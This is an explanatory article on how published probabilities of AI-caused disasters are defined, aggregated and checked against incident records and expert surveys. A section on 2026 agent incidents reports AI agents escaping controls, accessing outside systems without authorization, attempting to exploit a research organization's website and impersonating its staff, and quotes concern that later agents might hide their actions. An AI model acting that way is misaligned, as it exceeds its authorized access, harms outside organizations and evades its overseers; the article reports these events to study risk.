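# How likely are disasters caused by artificial intelligence? The published estimates and how they were made

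## What is being estimated, and what the probabilities mean

Researchers, forecasters and people inside AI companies have estimated how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a disaster. Some of their estimates concern an accident that kills fifty people, and others concern the death of everyone on Earth. They draw on incident records, surveys, forecasting tournaments, step-by-step arguments and engineering models. The published figures range from less than 0.01% to more than 99%. Some of that variation comes from disagreement about AI, but much of it arises because the forecasters are answering different questions.

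*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), published by the Forecasting Research Institute, covers the ninth round of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel surveyed in May and June 2026. The median AI expert on the panel gave a 62% chance to an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Alignment Science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. CBS News reported on his post in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

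One person could hold both figures without contradiction, because they are for different events. The death of everyone would also be an event with at least 50 deaths, so anyone who gives extinction a 10% probability by 2036 must give the smaller event at least 10% by then. But a high probability of the smaller event does not imply a high probability of extinction.

An estimate has a definite meaning only if four things are clear: the endpoint (the exact outcome), the horizon (the date by which it must have happened), the conditions (what the forecaster takes as given) and the link to AI (what must be true for the outcome to count as caused by AI). Hubinger's endpoint is the death of all humans, and his horizon is ten years. He stated no condition, but his worry concerns future systems. According to Financial Express's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), he later called the risk from today's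 models low, and his figure was a personal view, not Anthropic's.

### A ladder of endpoints

Besides the LEAP panel, four sources supply thresholds that recur in this subject. One is a question on a play-money prediction market, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives?* *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously in rounds, see one another's reasons and can revise their answers. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which Hadshar describes together with the Forecasting Research Institute, brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The last is a survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

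| Outcome | Threshold | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Local disaster | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | LEAP panel, Forecasting Research Institute |
| Local disaster | 100 deaths or $1 billion in losses | *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* |
| "Catastrophic" harm | For example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization | Saeri and colleagues |
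| Global catastrophe | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years, about 800 million people today | 2022 tournament and LEAP panel |
| Extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people remain | 2022 tournament, Hadshar |
| Extinction or disempowerment | Extinction, or an equally permanent and severe loss of human power | *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* |

The thresholds for global catastrophe and extinction are very far apart. A plague that killed 99% of humanity would leave 80 million people alive, 16,000 times the threshold in the tournament's extinction question. A forecaster who imagines ruined cities and scattered survivors is imagining a global catastrophe, and should give extinction a lower probability.

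The word "or" also matters in the lower thresholds, which can be met by either deaths or economic damage. The prediction market values each death at $10 million, so its threshold is 100 deaths or $1 billion. LEAP uses 50 deaths or $100 billion, which is $2 billion per death, while the Delphi study uses a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. A cyberattack that killed nobody and cost $150 billion would meet both of those thresholds. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify, and that the different thresholds for one level of severity may not be equivalent. Their figures for "catastrophic" harm are therefore not estimates of the chance of a million deaths.

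Disempowerment sits awkwardly at the top of the ladder, because humanity could reach it without climbing the other rungs. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate three permanent outcomes: the disappearance of every living human, a collapse from which civilization can never recover, and the permanent loss of meaningful human influence over the future. People might suffer the loss of influence while remaining numerous and prosperous. The authors accordingly split the total probability in two. If C is a civilization-scale catastrophe and E is any of the three permanent outcomes, then

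P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(E without C).

Suppose, for example, that a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 5% chance of leading to a permanent outcome. The chance of a permanent outcome by that route is 0.5%. If gradual disempowerment without any catastrophe has a 2% chance, the total chance of a permanent outcome is 2.5%, and most of it comes from a route with no death toll. A forecaster with these estimates would give a low answer to the tournament's extinction question and a much higher one to the survey's.

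In informal talk, people use "p(doom)", from the mathematical notation for probability, to cover all of these endpoints. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have coined the term in a 2009 comment on the forum LessWrong. AI researchers and the rationalist community around that forum used it as shorthand, and it reached the newspapers in 2023, after the release of GPT-4, when prominent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn of the dangers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes p(doom) as a subjective probability with no standard method of calculation, and says that "doom" may cover extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilization, among other things. Two people who put p(doom) at 10% and 40% could therefore agree on the probability of extinction and differ only in what else they count as doom.

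### Horizons and conditions

To compare estimates with different time horizons, one can convert each into a yearly rate. Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of happening within ten years, and the risk is the same every year. The chance of avoiding it for all ten years is 90%, so if r is the yearly risk, (1 − r)¹⁰ = 0.90. Solving for r gives 1 − 0.90^(1/10), or about 1.05% a year.

A 10% risk over ten years is equivalent to a constant risk of about 1.05% a year. Dividing by ten gives 1%, which is close enough, but division is too inaccurate for larger probabilities. For example, a 62% risk over the twenty-four and a half years from mid-2026 to the end of 2050 works out to 3.9% a year, while division gives 2.5%. The time horizon matters far more than the conversion method. A risk of 1.05% a year, continued to 2100, adds up to about 54%. If a forecaster gives 10% by 2100, that means a constant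 risk of about 0.14% a year, or only 1.4% over the first decade.

A constant rate is a doubtful assumption for AI, though it suits asteroid strikes, whose causes stay the same from one century to the next. AI systems change every few months, and someone who thinks today's models are safe and later ones dangerous, as Hubinger does, expects most of the decade's risk to fall near its end. After that, the rate might drop because engineers had learned to control the systems or governments had stopped building them.

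A second reason for doubt is that the rate itself is uncertain. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that advanced AI is harmless and that it carries a 20% risk of disaster per decade. Her figure for the first decade is 10%. If that decade passes without a disaster, she has some evidence for the harmless view, and her figure for the next decade falls to about 9%. Her probability of a disaster by 2100 is about 40%, rather than the 54% implied by a constant 10% risk per decade, and it never exceeds 50% however far ahead she looks.

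LEAP's answers do not follow a constant rate either. On the assumption of rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a global catastrophe caused by AI a 5% chance by 2050 and 10% by 2100. That comes to about 0.2% a year until 2050 and half as much afterwards. (Medians for different dates may reflect different people, so the comparison is rough.)

The 10% estimate assumes rapid AI progress, and the answer depends heavily on that assumption. In the panel's rapid scenario, AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. In its slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, and the median for 2100 is 2%. Neither figure is an overall estimate. An expert who gave those two answers, and who put the chance of the rapid scenario at 30% and the slow one at 70%, would have an overall estimate of 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%, or 4.4%. Saeri and colleagues instead had experts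 answer once assuming that organizations and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards, and once assuming pragmatic mitigations.

People can easily leave out the condition when they repeat a probability. *Samotsvety probabilities for potential precursors of existential risk* (Samotsvety, 2024) reports the answers and comments of the members of a small forecasting team. One member put the chance of artificial superintelligence within ten years at about 40%, and the chance of a million deaths from AI, given superintelligence, at about 70%. Multiplying these gives about a 28% chance of both, so quoting the 70% without its condition more than doubles the forecast.

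Some forecasters still disagree about AI after their estimates are put on the same footing. Hubinger's figure implies a chance above 10% that more than a tenth of humanity dies by about 2036, since extinction would include that. The median LEAP expert gave a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2050, assuming the rapid scenario. The LEAP figure is lower even though the outcome is less extreme than extinction, the period is fourteen years longer and the scenario makes disaster more likely.

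### When AI counts as the cause

Forecasters also have to decide what "caused by AI" covers. In a malfunction, a system fails at the job its operators gave it, as when an AI pilot crashes an aircraft. In misuse, a person uses a system to do harm, and the question is how much AI increased that person's ability to do it, which is called uplift. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop a system. AI may also be one of several causes, as in a war that begins partly because commanders trusted a faulty AI analysis.

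The prediction market *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* counts an event only if it follows directly from what the AI did or produced and would not have happened without it. Ordinary software bugs do not count, nor do simple models built for one narrow purpose, such as reading printed text. According to a clarification, a disaster counts if a person tells an AI to cause it and leaves the planning to the system, but not if the AI only served as a research assistant. An epidemic planned by an attacker who used a chatbot to look up methods would therefore not count, though it would belong in the Delphi study's category of weapons and cyberattacks, which includes deliberate human use of AI as a tool.

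That study has a separate category for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could lead to mass harm through misuse, accident or misalignment (a system's pursuit of goals that its makers did not intend). Saeri and colleagues concede that an AI that helped to make a bioweapon would plausibly belong in both categories. Adding up the probabilities of their 24 risks would therefore count some disasters twice.

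"Loss of control" has no settled meaning. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, compared the definitions in use and found that even the two with the broadest backing differ. The International AI Safety Report describes a situation with no clear path to regaining control, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees: deviation, which people can contain fairly easily; bounded loss of control, which they can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost; and strict loss of control, which is permanent and includes extinction. A probability of "loss of control" that doesn't specify the degree could refer to anything from a deviation to human extinction.

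The forum exchange *Is one question combining the risk of “too much” AI use* quotes one of the broadest definitions, which covers any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Under this definition, a nuclear war could qualify if better rules for military AI would have prevented it, even if a human gave the order to fire.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, separate groups of respondents answered two versions of a question, and the narrower version received the higher probability. The median chance that "future AI advances" would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, while the median chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome was 10%. The outcome cannot be more likely to come from a failure of control than from AI advances in general, because such a failure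 is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause it. The more vivid description of the cause seems to have raised the answers, which is a reason not to rely on a difference of a few percentage points between surveys.

### Frequency and degree of belief

Probability has two common meanings. The first is frequency, the share of cases in which something happens. An insurer who says that 2% of drivers will crash next year bases this on counts of crashes among many similar drivers, and can check it against next year's count. The second is degree of belief, or how strongly a person expects something. Someone who gives an event a 10% probability should be willing to pay up to ten cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event occurs. Degrees of belief can differ from person to person, but they still have to follow the rules of probability. For example, nobody can coherently give extinction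 from AI a higher probability than extinction from all causes together.

A probability of human extinction can only be a degree of belief, not a frequency, because extinction has never happened, can happen only once, and cannot be counted across similar civilizations. Local disasters could in principle have a measured frequency, because AI accidents accumulate and people can count them. But the LEAP experts' 62% is also a degree of belief, about systems that mostly do not exist yet. Saeri and colleagues note that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies."

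People also use degrees of belief to assess risks other than AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk assessment, compares AI risk with the dangers that engineers warned of before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. The essay argues that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities taken from expert judgment. Critics doubt that such numbers deserve any weight when the event has no precedent.

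Where precedents exist, forecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in comparable past cases. Teams in the 2022 tournament did this for epidemics. They most often estimated a 0.3% to 0.35% chance per year of a pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years, and several noted that this adds up to 20% to 24% by 2100. They then argued about whether new technology should change the figure. The base rate was partly a matter of judgment, because it depended on which centuries and outbreaks a team included. Choosing comparable cases is harder for AI, because they might be software failures, industrial accidents, new weapons or the arrival of a more capable species, and each gives a different starting point.

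Without a usable base rate, researchers turn to expert elicitation, a planned procedure for getting probabilities from people who know a subject. The procedure can affect the result enormously. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed to a survey of the general public in which asking for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. A member of the institute's staff, replying in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team and guessed that it would be smaller for experts with settled views and for superforecasters used to probabilities. That guess is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times weaker would turn 5% into 0.005%.

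### Checking a forecaster's record

One can test degrees of belief once the events have either happened or not. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 10% probability happen about one time in ten, events she gives 70% happen about seven times in ten, and so on. Calibration alone is a weak test. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

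The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, also rewards forecasters for distinguishing wet days from dry ones. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over many forecasts, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event fails to happen and 0.81 if it happens. The forecaster who always says 30% averages 0.21, while a rival who says 90% before every wet day and 10% before every dry one averages 0.01. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% gets the best expected score by saying 10%, so there is no advantage in exaggerating.

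The test has little power for rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives 1% to each of a hundred unrelated disasters, another gives each of them 0.1%, and none happens. The chance of that outcome is about 37% if the first forecaster is right and about 90% if the second is, so even a hundred questions favor the lower figure only mildly, despite the tenfold difference between the forecasts. Extinction is a single question, and if it happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. The remaining evidence is indirect, such as a forecaster's good record on other questions. Superforecasters have earned their records on forecasts that look up to about two years ahead.

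### From many answers to one number

Most published estimates summarize the answers of a group, and the choice of summary can change the reported figure severalfold. If five experts give probabilities of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 70%, the median is 5% and the mean is about 17%.

The mean is 17.2%, and most of that comes from the single answer of 70%. The median, the middle answer, is 5%. Forecasting groups often use the geometric mean of odds instead. This means converting each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplying the five odds together, taking the fifth root and converting the result back into a probability. Here the odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.111 and 2.33, the fifth root of their product is 0.0425, and the probability is 0.0425/1.0425, or about 4.1%. The mean of the same five answers is more than four times as high.

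The mean suits someone who thinks one of the five experts is right but has no idea which. The median is little affected by extreme answers at either end, but it would be the same if the highest answer were 11%. With the geometric mean of odds, if all five experts learn the same new fact and update on it correctly, pooling their answers before or after the update gives the same result. This is not generally true of the mean. But the geometric mean of odds is sensitive to answers near zero. If the lowest expert says 0.001% instead of 0.1%, it drops from 4.1% to 1.7%, while the mean barely changes. A single answer of exactly zero would make it zero, whatever the other four answers were.

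In Samotsvety's list of potential precursors of existential risk, six members gave AI probabilities of 10%, 1%, 40%, 16%, 2% and 35%, and the team published an aggregate of 9.7%. The page labels this a geometric mean of probabilities, but it matches the geometric mean of odds; the geometric mean of the probabilities is 8.7%. The ordinary mean is 17.3% and the median is 13%. One member said they wavered between 0.2% and 20% and might as well average the two. That range is wider than the gap between any two of these summary figures.

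The same gap appears in large surveys, where a minority of very high answers pulls up the mean. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* surveyed researchers in 2023, and 1,321 of them answered its general question about extinction or severe disempowerment. Their mean answer was 16.2% and their median answer was 5%. A newspaper could accurately report either that AI researchers on average see about a one-in-six chance of such an outcome or that the typical researcher sees a one-in-twenty chance.

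## What records of past incidents say about local disasters

To estimate a base rate for local disasters, a forecaster can start with records of past AI accidents. Most of these records come from two collections. Members of the public and a team of editors compile the AI Incident Database from published reports, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) compiles the other collection using software that searches the world's news. The AI Risk Initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) grades the severity of entries in the AI Incident Database.

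### How an event enters the record

The AI Incident Database covers "harms or near harms" that AI systems have caused in the real world. Anyone can submit a report, and the editors group reports of the same event under one incident number. The editors often cannot establish what happened, so many incident titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly". *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and concludes that some uncertainty about causes, severity and the extent of harm is unavoidable.

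The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort news events into these categories. A small model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The models then label each article about an event separately, and the majority of those labels can overturn the event's label. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to enter as a separate event, so a long-running story can count more than once.

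The hazard category is broad. In September 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed a television interview as a hazard. In the interview, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

MIT's severity grades also come from a language model. According to *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), one request has the model summarize the reports and list the harms, and a separate request has it rate the harms in ten categories. The second request leaves out the commentary in the original reports because that commentary had led to errors. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a scale from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"). Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a rating one or two points away from a human's, which is a large error on a five-point scale.

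Human graders disagree too. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently graded ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a measure where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final consensus at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other, but that standard is easy to meet because the reviewers agreed so little.

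Attributing deaths to AI is even harder. One entry in the AI Incident Database concerns Google's earthquake alerts for Android phones, which reportedly underestimated the 2023 earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. The earthquake killed more than 50,000. The alert system caused none of those deaths, but a better warning might have prevented an unknown number of them. Attributing 1% of the deaths to the failure would add an AI disaster with more than 500 deaths to the record, whereas counting only deaths directly caused by AI would add none.

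### The totals and the worst events

By mid-November 2026, the AI Incident Database's numbering had reached 1828. The OECD total was about 18,100 in early October, roughly ten times as high, because the OECD's software searches automatically and includes hazards. The OECD total had earlier fallen from about 17,629, when the newest entries were from September 14, to about 17,048 on the OECD's page two days later. The drop may be because the OECD is reclassifying its older entries with its current method.

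Stanford University's AI Index counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), which cites these figures, calls them severe underestimates and interprets the increase as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can check its safety. The counts alone can't show this, because they would also rise if AI were equally safe and more people used it. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

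The editors' choices also affect the counts. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the database gained 148 incident numbers between May and July 2026. After reports of fake election videos in Kosovo, he searched the local press for earlier cases, and a cluster of Kosovo incidents entered the database. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

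Most entries are far below any disaster threshold. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analyzed MIT's grades for 1,498 incidents. Direct financial harm was rated 1 in 1,166 of them and 5 in only ten. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, about half of reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images, so a rise in the total is largely a rise in fakes and fraud and has little bearing on the chance of an incident that kills fifty people. The sums in these cases can be large, but they are still well below the thresholds in the forecasting questions. One entry from 2026 concerns scam networks linked to $75 million in proceeds, less than a thousandth of LEAP's $100 billion threshold.

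Only a few events might count as local disasters, and each is disputable. One 2018 entry in the MIT data lists airline passengers and crew as the victims and rates the direct physical harm as 4. Those details fit Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed that October after flight-control software repeatedly pushed its nose down. All 189 people on board died, and another 737 MAX crash five months later killed 157. But the software followed a fixed rule and was not trained on data. The prediction market *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* excludes ordinary software faults, and a forecaster who does the same would probably exclude both crashes.

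Atherton's roundup also lists a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026 that reportedly involved a "purportedly AI-enabled" targeting system. The roundup gives no death toll. Even if more than fifty people died, the strike would count as an AI disaster only if the system had contributed enough to the choice of target. So a forecaster can reasonably count either no AI disasters with fifty deaths or several.

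### Automated driving, where someone counts the miles

An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the amount of use, and for most kinds of AI nobody knows the amount of use. Automated driving in California is an exception, because state law requires every company that tests autonomous vehicles on public roads to report collisions within ten days and its total autonomous miles every year.

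In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used these reports to check the AI Incident Database. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database had at most four driverless-car incidents in any month, while the state received as many as 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.123, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect step and 0 that they had no linear relation. Allowing for delays in press coverage did not raise it much. News coverage was therefore a very poor guide to when collisions became more or less common.

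From late 2020 to late 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while the cars drove more, so the number of incidents per million miles fell. This decline is weak evidence of improvement, because a change at least this large in either direction would appear about 27% of the time even if the true rate had not changed.

Companies testing driverless cars must report their collisions, while human drivers leave many minor ones unreported, so comparing reported collision rates would make driverless cars look worse than they are. A fair comparison uses the same kinds of roads and counts only crashes serious enough for both groups to report, such as those with injuries.

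Operators can predict injury crashes in the near future quite well if they have a good estimate of the crash rate. If a fleet has one injury crash per million miles and will drive ten million miles next month, its operator should expect about ten, and usually between 4 and 17. Deaths are much rarer, so evidence about them accumulates more slowly. American drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash before the 95% upper bound on its own rate fell to the human rate.

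Incident data is poorer for driver-assistance systems, which leave a human responsible for the car. Deaths linked to these systems go back at least to a Tesla crash in 2016. Atherton's roundup includes a fatal crash at a Texas home in which the driver reportedly said that the assistance mode was on, though a driver in that position has an obvious reason to blame the car. California's mileage reports do not cover ordinary drivers who use these systems, and Abraham and colleagues exclude Tesla incidents from their expert analysis because a human was supervising.

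These figures are of little help in estimating the chance of an accident with fifty deaths. Crash rates describe cars that fail one at a time, but every car in a fleet may run the same software. The 2026 roundup includes a report that Waymo's robotaxis entered closed freeway construction zones in both Arizona and California. A more dangerous shared fault, perhaps from a bad update, could cause many crashes within an hour, even in a fleet with a very low crash rate over the previous 100 million miles.

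### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose a forecaster excludes all the disputed cases and concludes that AI has caused no event with at least fifty deaths in the past ten years. If p is the yearly probability of such an event, the chance of ten years without one is (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. This is the 95% upper bound on p, because with any higher value, ten years without such an event would have had less than a 5% chance.

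The bound is the highest value that fits the record reasonably well, not a best guess. Laplace's rule of succession gives a best guess of (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s events in n years. The rule follows from initially assuming that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely and updating on the record. With no events in ten years, it gives 1/12, or about 8.3%, for the next year.

Laplace's rule also covers longer periods. After n years without an event, the probability of at least one in the next m years is m/(n + m + 1), which gives about 69% for the roughly twenty-four years to the end of 2050. (Using 1/12 for every year would give 88%, which is too high because each further year without an event should lower the estimate.) The 69% is close to the 62% from the LEAP panel's median expert, but this doesn't confirm either figure, because Laplace's rule uses no information about AI and would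 give the same answer for any disaster that had not happened in ten years.

The rule's estimate also depends on when the count begins. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gives about four years without a disaster and an estimate of 1/6, while counting from the founding of the field in 1956 gives about seventy years and an estimate of 1/72. Including one disputed event in the ten-year record, such as the Lion Air crash, doubles the estimate from 1/12 to 1/6.

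Growth in the use of AI weakens the evidence much more. Suppose that use doubles every year and the risk per unit of use stays the same. Next year's use will then about equal that of the past ten years combined (1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512 = 1,023, and the next term is 1,024). If the chance of at least one disaster over the past ten years was 95%, the chance next year is also 95%. The absence of past disasters therefore rules out almost nothing, because the upper bound for next year is 95% rather than 26%.

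The kinds of AI systems in use also change. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that between 2021 and 2025 the share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell, while the share that someone caused on purpose rose every year. A forecaster who measured the rate of malfunctions in 2021 would have had good data on a shrinking share of incidents. The past decade contains almost no experience with AI agents, which take actions on computer systems with little supervision.

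Underreporting matters less for local disasters than for small incidents, because journalists rarely miss an accident with fifty deaths. They may never learn, however, that an AI system was involved.

### Extending the record to larger events

With no large events to count, a forecaster can try to infer their frequency from smaller ones. The usual tool is a power law, which fits the sizes of earthquakes and some other hazards reasonably well. Under a power law, the frequency of events with at least x deaths is proportional to x^(−a), and a larger exponent a means that frequency falls faster as size increases. For example, 1,000 deaths is twenty times fifty, so if a is 1, events with at least 1,000 deaths are 1/20 as frequent as events with at least fifty. If a is 0.5, they are 1/√20 as frequent, or about 1/4.5.

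| Size of event | Frequency relative to events with at least 50 deaths, if a = 0.5 | If a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 deaths | 1 in 4.5 | 1 in 20 |
| At least 1 million deaths | 1 in 140 | 1 in 20,000 |
| At least 800 million deaths | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 16 million |

A small difference in the exponent makes an enormous difference to the estimated frequency of the largest events. When the exponent a is 0.5, large events also account for most of the deaths, because an event twenty times as large is only 4.5 times as rare.

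The estimate of a from n events above some minimum size is n divided by the sum of ln(x/minimum) over those events, where x is the size of each event. Its standard error, or typical error, is about a/√n. With ten events and an estimate of 0.75, the standard error is about 0.24, so ten events are too few to distinguish between 0.5 and 1. There are not even ten undisputed AI events with at least fifty deaths, and a forecaster who used smaller events would face the reporting problem again. Journalists overlook many accidents with one death but few with thirty, so the sample contains too many large events, which makes the estimate of a too low and large disasters look more likely than they are.

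Published work has not solved this. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as at an early stage and mostly concerned with causes and general patterns. *RiskNet* (2026) fits a power law with an exponent of about 2.53 to 54,386 incidents drawn from about 265,000 news reports, but it measures the size of an incident by the number of reports about it, not the harm it did. A celebrity deepfake may therefore count as a large incident because it produced hundreds of articles, even if nobody died.

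Giudici and colleagues come closer to measuring harm, but they treat MIT's grades only as ranks, which don't measure how many times worse a 5 is than a 4. Their indices measure how unevenly incidents are spread across the grades. Environmental harm is the most concentrated category, even though most of its direct grades are at the bottom of the scale. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index does not by itself mean greater severity.

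*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) projects the number of incidents forward from OECD data covering January 2018 to October 2024. The monthly count passed 500 by late 2023 and peaked at 844 in early 2024. In November 2024, the OECD replaced its older classification software with language models, so later counts could differ from the projection because of the new software alone. The projection also covers all incidents and does not show how many will be deadly.

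The power law has a deeper problem if the largest disasters would have different causes from the smaller ones. With Laplace's 8.3% a year for events with at least fifty deaths, and the heavier tail, with a at 0.5, the chance of an event with 800 million deaths is about 0.002% a year, or 0.05% by the end of 2050. The median LEAP expert gave a global catastrophe from AI a 5% chance by 2050 in the rapid scenario, which is about a hundred times as high. Someone can accept both the experts' figure and the exponent if they expect the catastrophe to come from an engineered epidemic or a loss of control, because a history of car crashes and chatbot failures contains no smaller versions of these to extrapolate from.

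### The agent incidents of 2026 as near misses

The events closest to a small-scale loss of control occurred in 2026, when AI agents accessed the systems of real organizations without authorization. A September entry in the OECD's monitor describes models from OpenAI and Anthropic that escaped their controls, accessed outside systems and caused disruptions. According to the AI Incident Database, agents that the safety-testing firm Trajectory Labs was evaluating in late October tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organization, and impersonated its staff. The OECD classifies the September events as an incident because they caused harm, but someone estimating the likelihood of mass deaths would count them as near misses.

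Some researchers think such events are very significant. Globaia's *Real-world incident record* quotes Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, as writing that one of them felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She also doubted that a later group of agents would give such a clear warning, because it might hide its actions. If she is right, a year with few reported incidents after 2026 would be weak evidence of safety. Her "more than 50%" describes how far the agents seemed to have progressed toward a takeover, not how likely a takeover is. The remaining steps could be much harder than the ones the agents completed, or easier.

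Safety engineers usually estimate the risk of a disaster by multiplying the rate of near misses by the chance that a near miss turns into a disaster. With six near misses a year, the yearly risk is about 6% if that chance is 1%, and about 0.06% if it is 0.01%. Incident records can help estimate the rate, but they provide little evidence about the chance of escalation. Six near misses without a disaster give a 95% upper bound of 39% on that chance, and lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 near misses without a disaster.

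A near miss can still change an estimate by shifting probability from one view of AI to another. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% probability to the view that agents often exceed their authority, and 80% to the view that they seldom do. The first view implies a 10% risk of disaster over a decade and the second 1%, so her overall estimate is 2.8%. Agents then break into a real company's systems. If she thinks this was three times as likely under the first view as under the second, her probability for the first view rises to 43%, and her estimate of disaster rises to 4.9%.

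How much she should change her estimate depends on where the agents were running. Testers often give agents hacking tools and difficult targets, so a break-in during a test is less surprising than one by an office assistant and should change her estimate less. A break-in raises her estimate of what agents will do, but if developers learn from it and isolate their tests properly, she may also have reason to lower her estimate of what agents will be able to reach.

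## Surveys of AI researchers

No recorded AI incident has come close to a global catastrophe, so researchers who want a probability for one usually ask people to estimate it. The first polls surveyed small groups. In July 2008, participants in an informal poll at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction by 2100. A later poll of people who work on AI risk produced notably higher estimates, according to a commenter in the forum thread *existential risk from ai survey results*, although people who choose to attend a conference about catastrophes might also be expected to give high ones.

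A few years later the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom invited about 550 people with some claim to expertise in AI to take a survey, and about 170 replied. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely human-level AI was to be extremely bad for humanity in the long run, meaning an existential catastrophe. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields gave about 20%, and people in ordinary technical research about 7%. The average from such a poll depends heavily on how many people from each group reply.

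### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. To avoid choosing the experts itself, it writes to every researcher it can reach who has recently published in certain leading venues. In 2016 and 2022 these were two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. From 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal.

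| Round | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Median probability of extinction or disempowerment, general question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | about 22% | Not asked |
| 2022 | about 4,300 | 738 | about 17% | 5% |
| October 2023 | about 20,000 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |
| December 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052, of whom AI Impacts analyzed 1,580 | 10% | 10% |

In 2016, AI Impacts sent out 1,634 survey invitations. It asked only about the long-run effect of human-level AI, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance that it would be extremely bad. Astral Codex Ten describes this as a survey of 1,634 experts, "5% of whom predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome", which mistakes the number of invitations for the number of respondents and the median probability for a share of the experts. If 5% of experts were certain of disaster and the rest ruled it out, the median probability would be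 zero.

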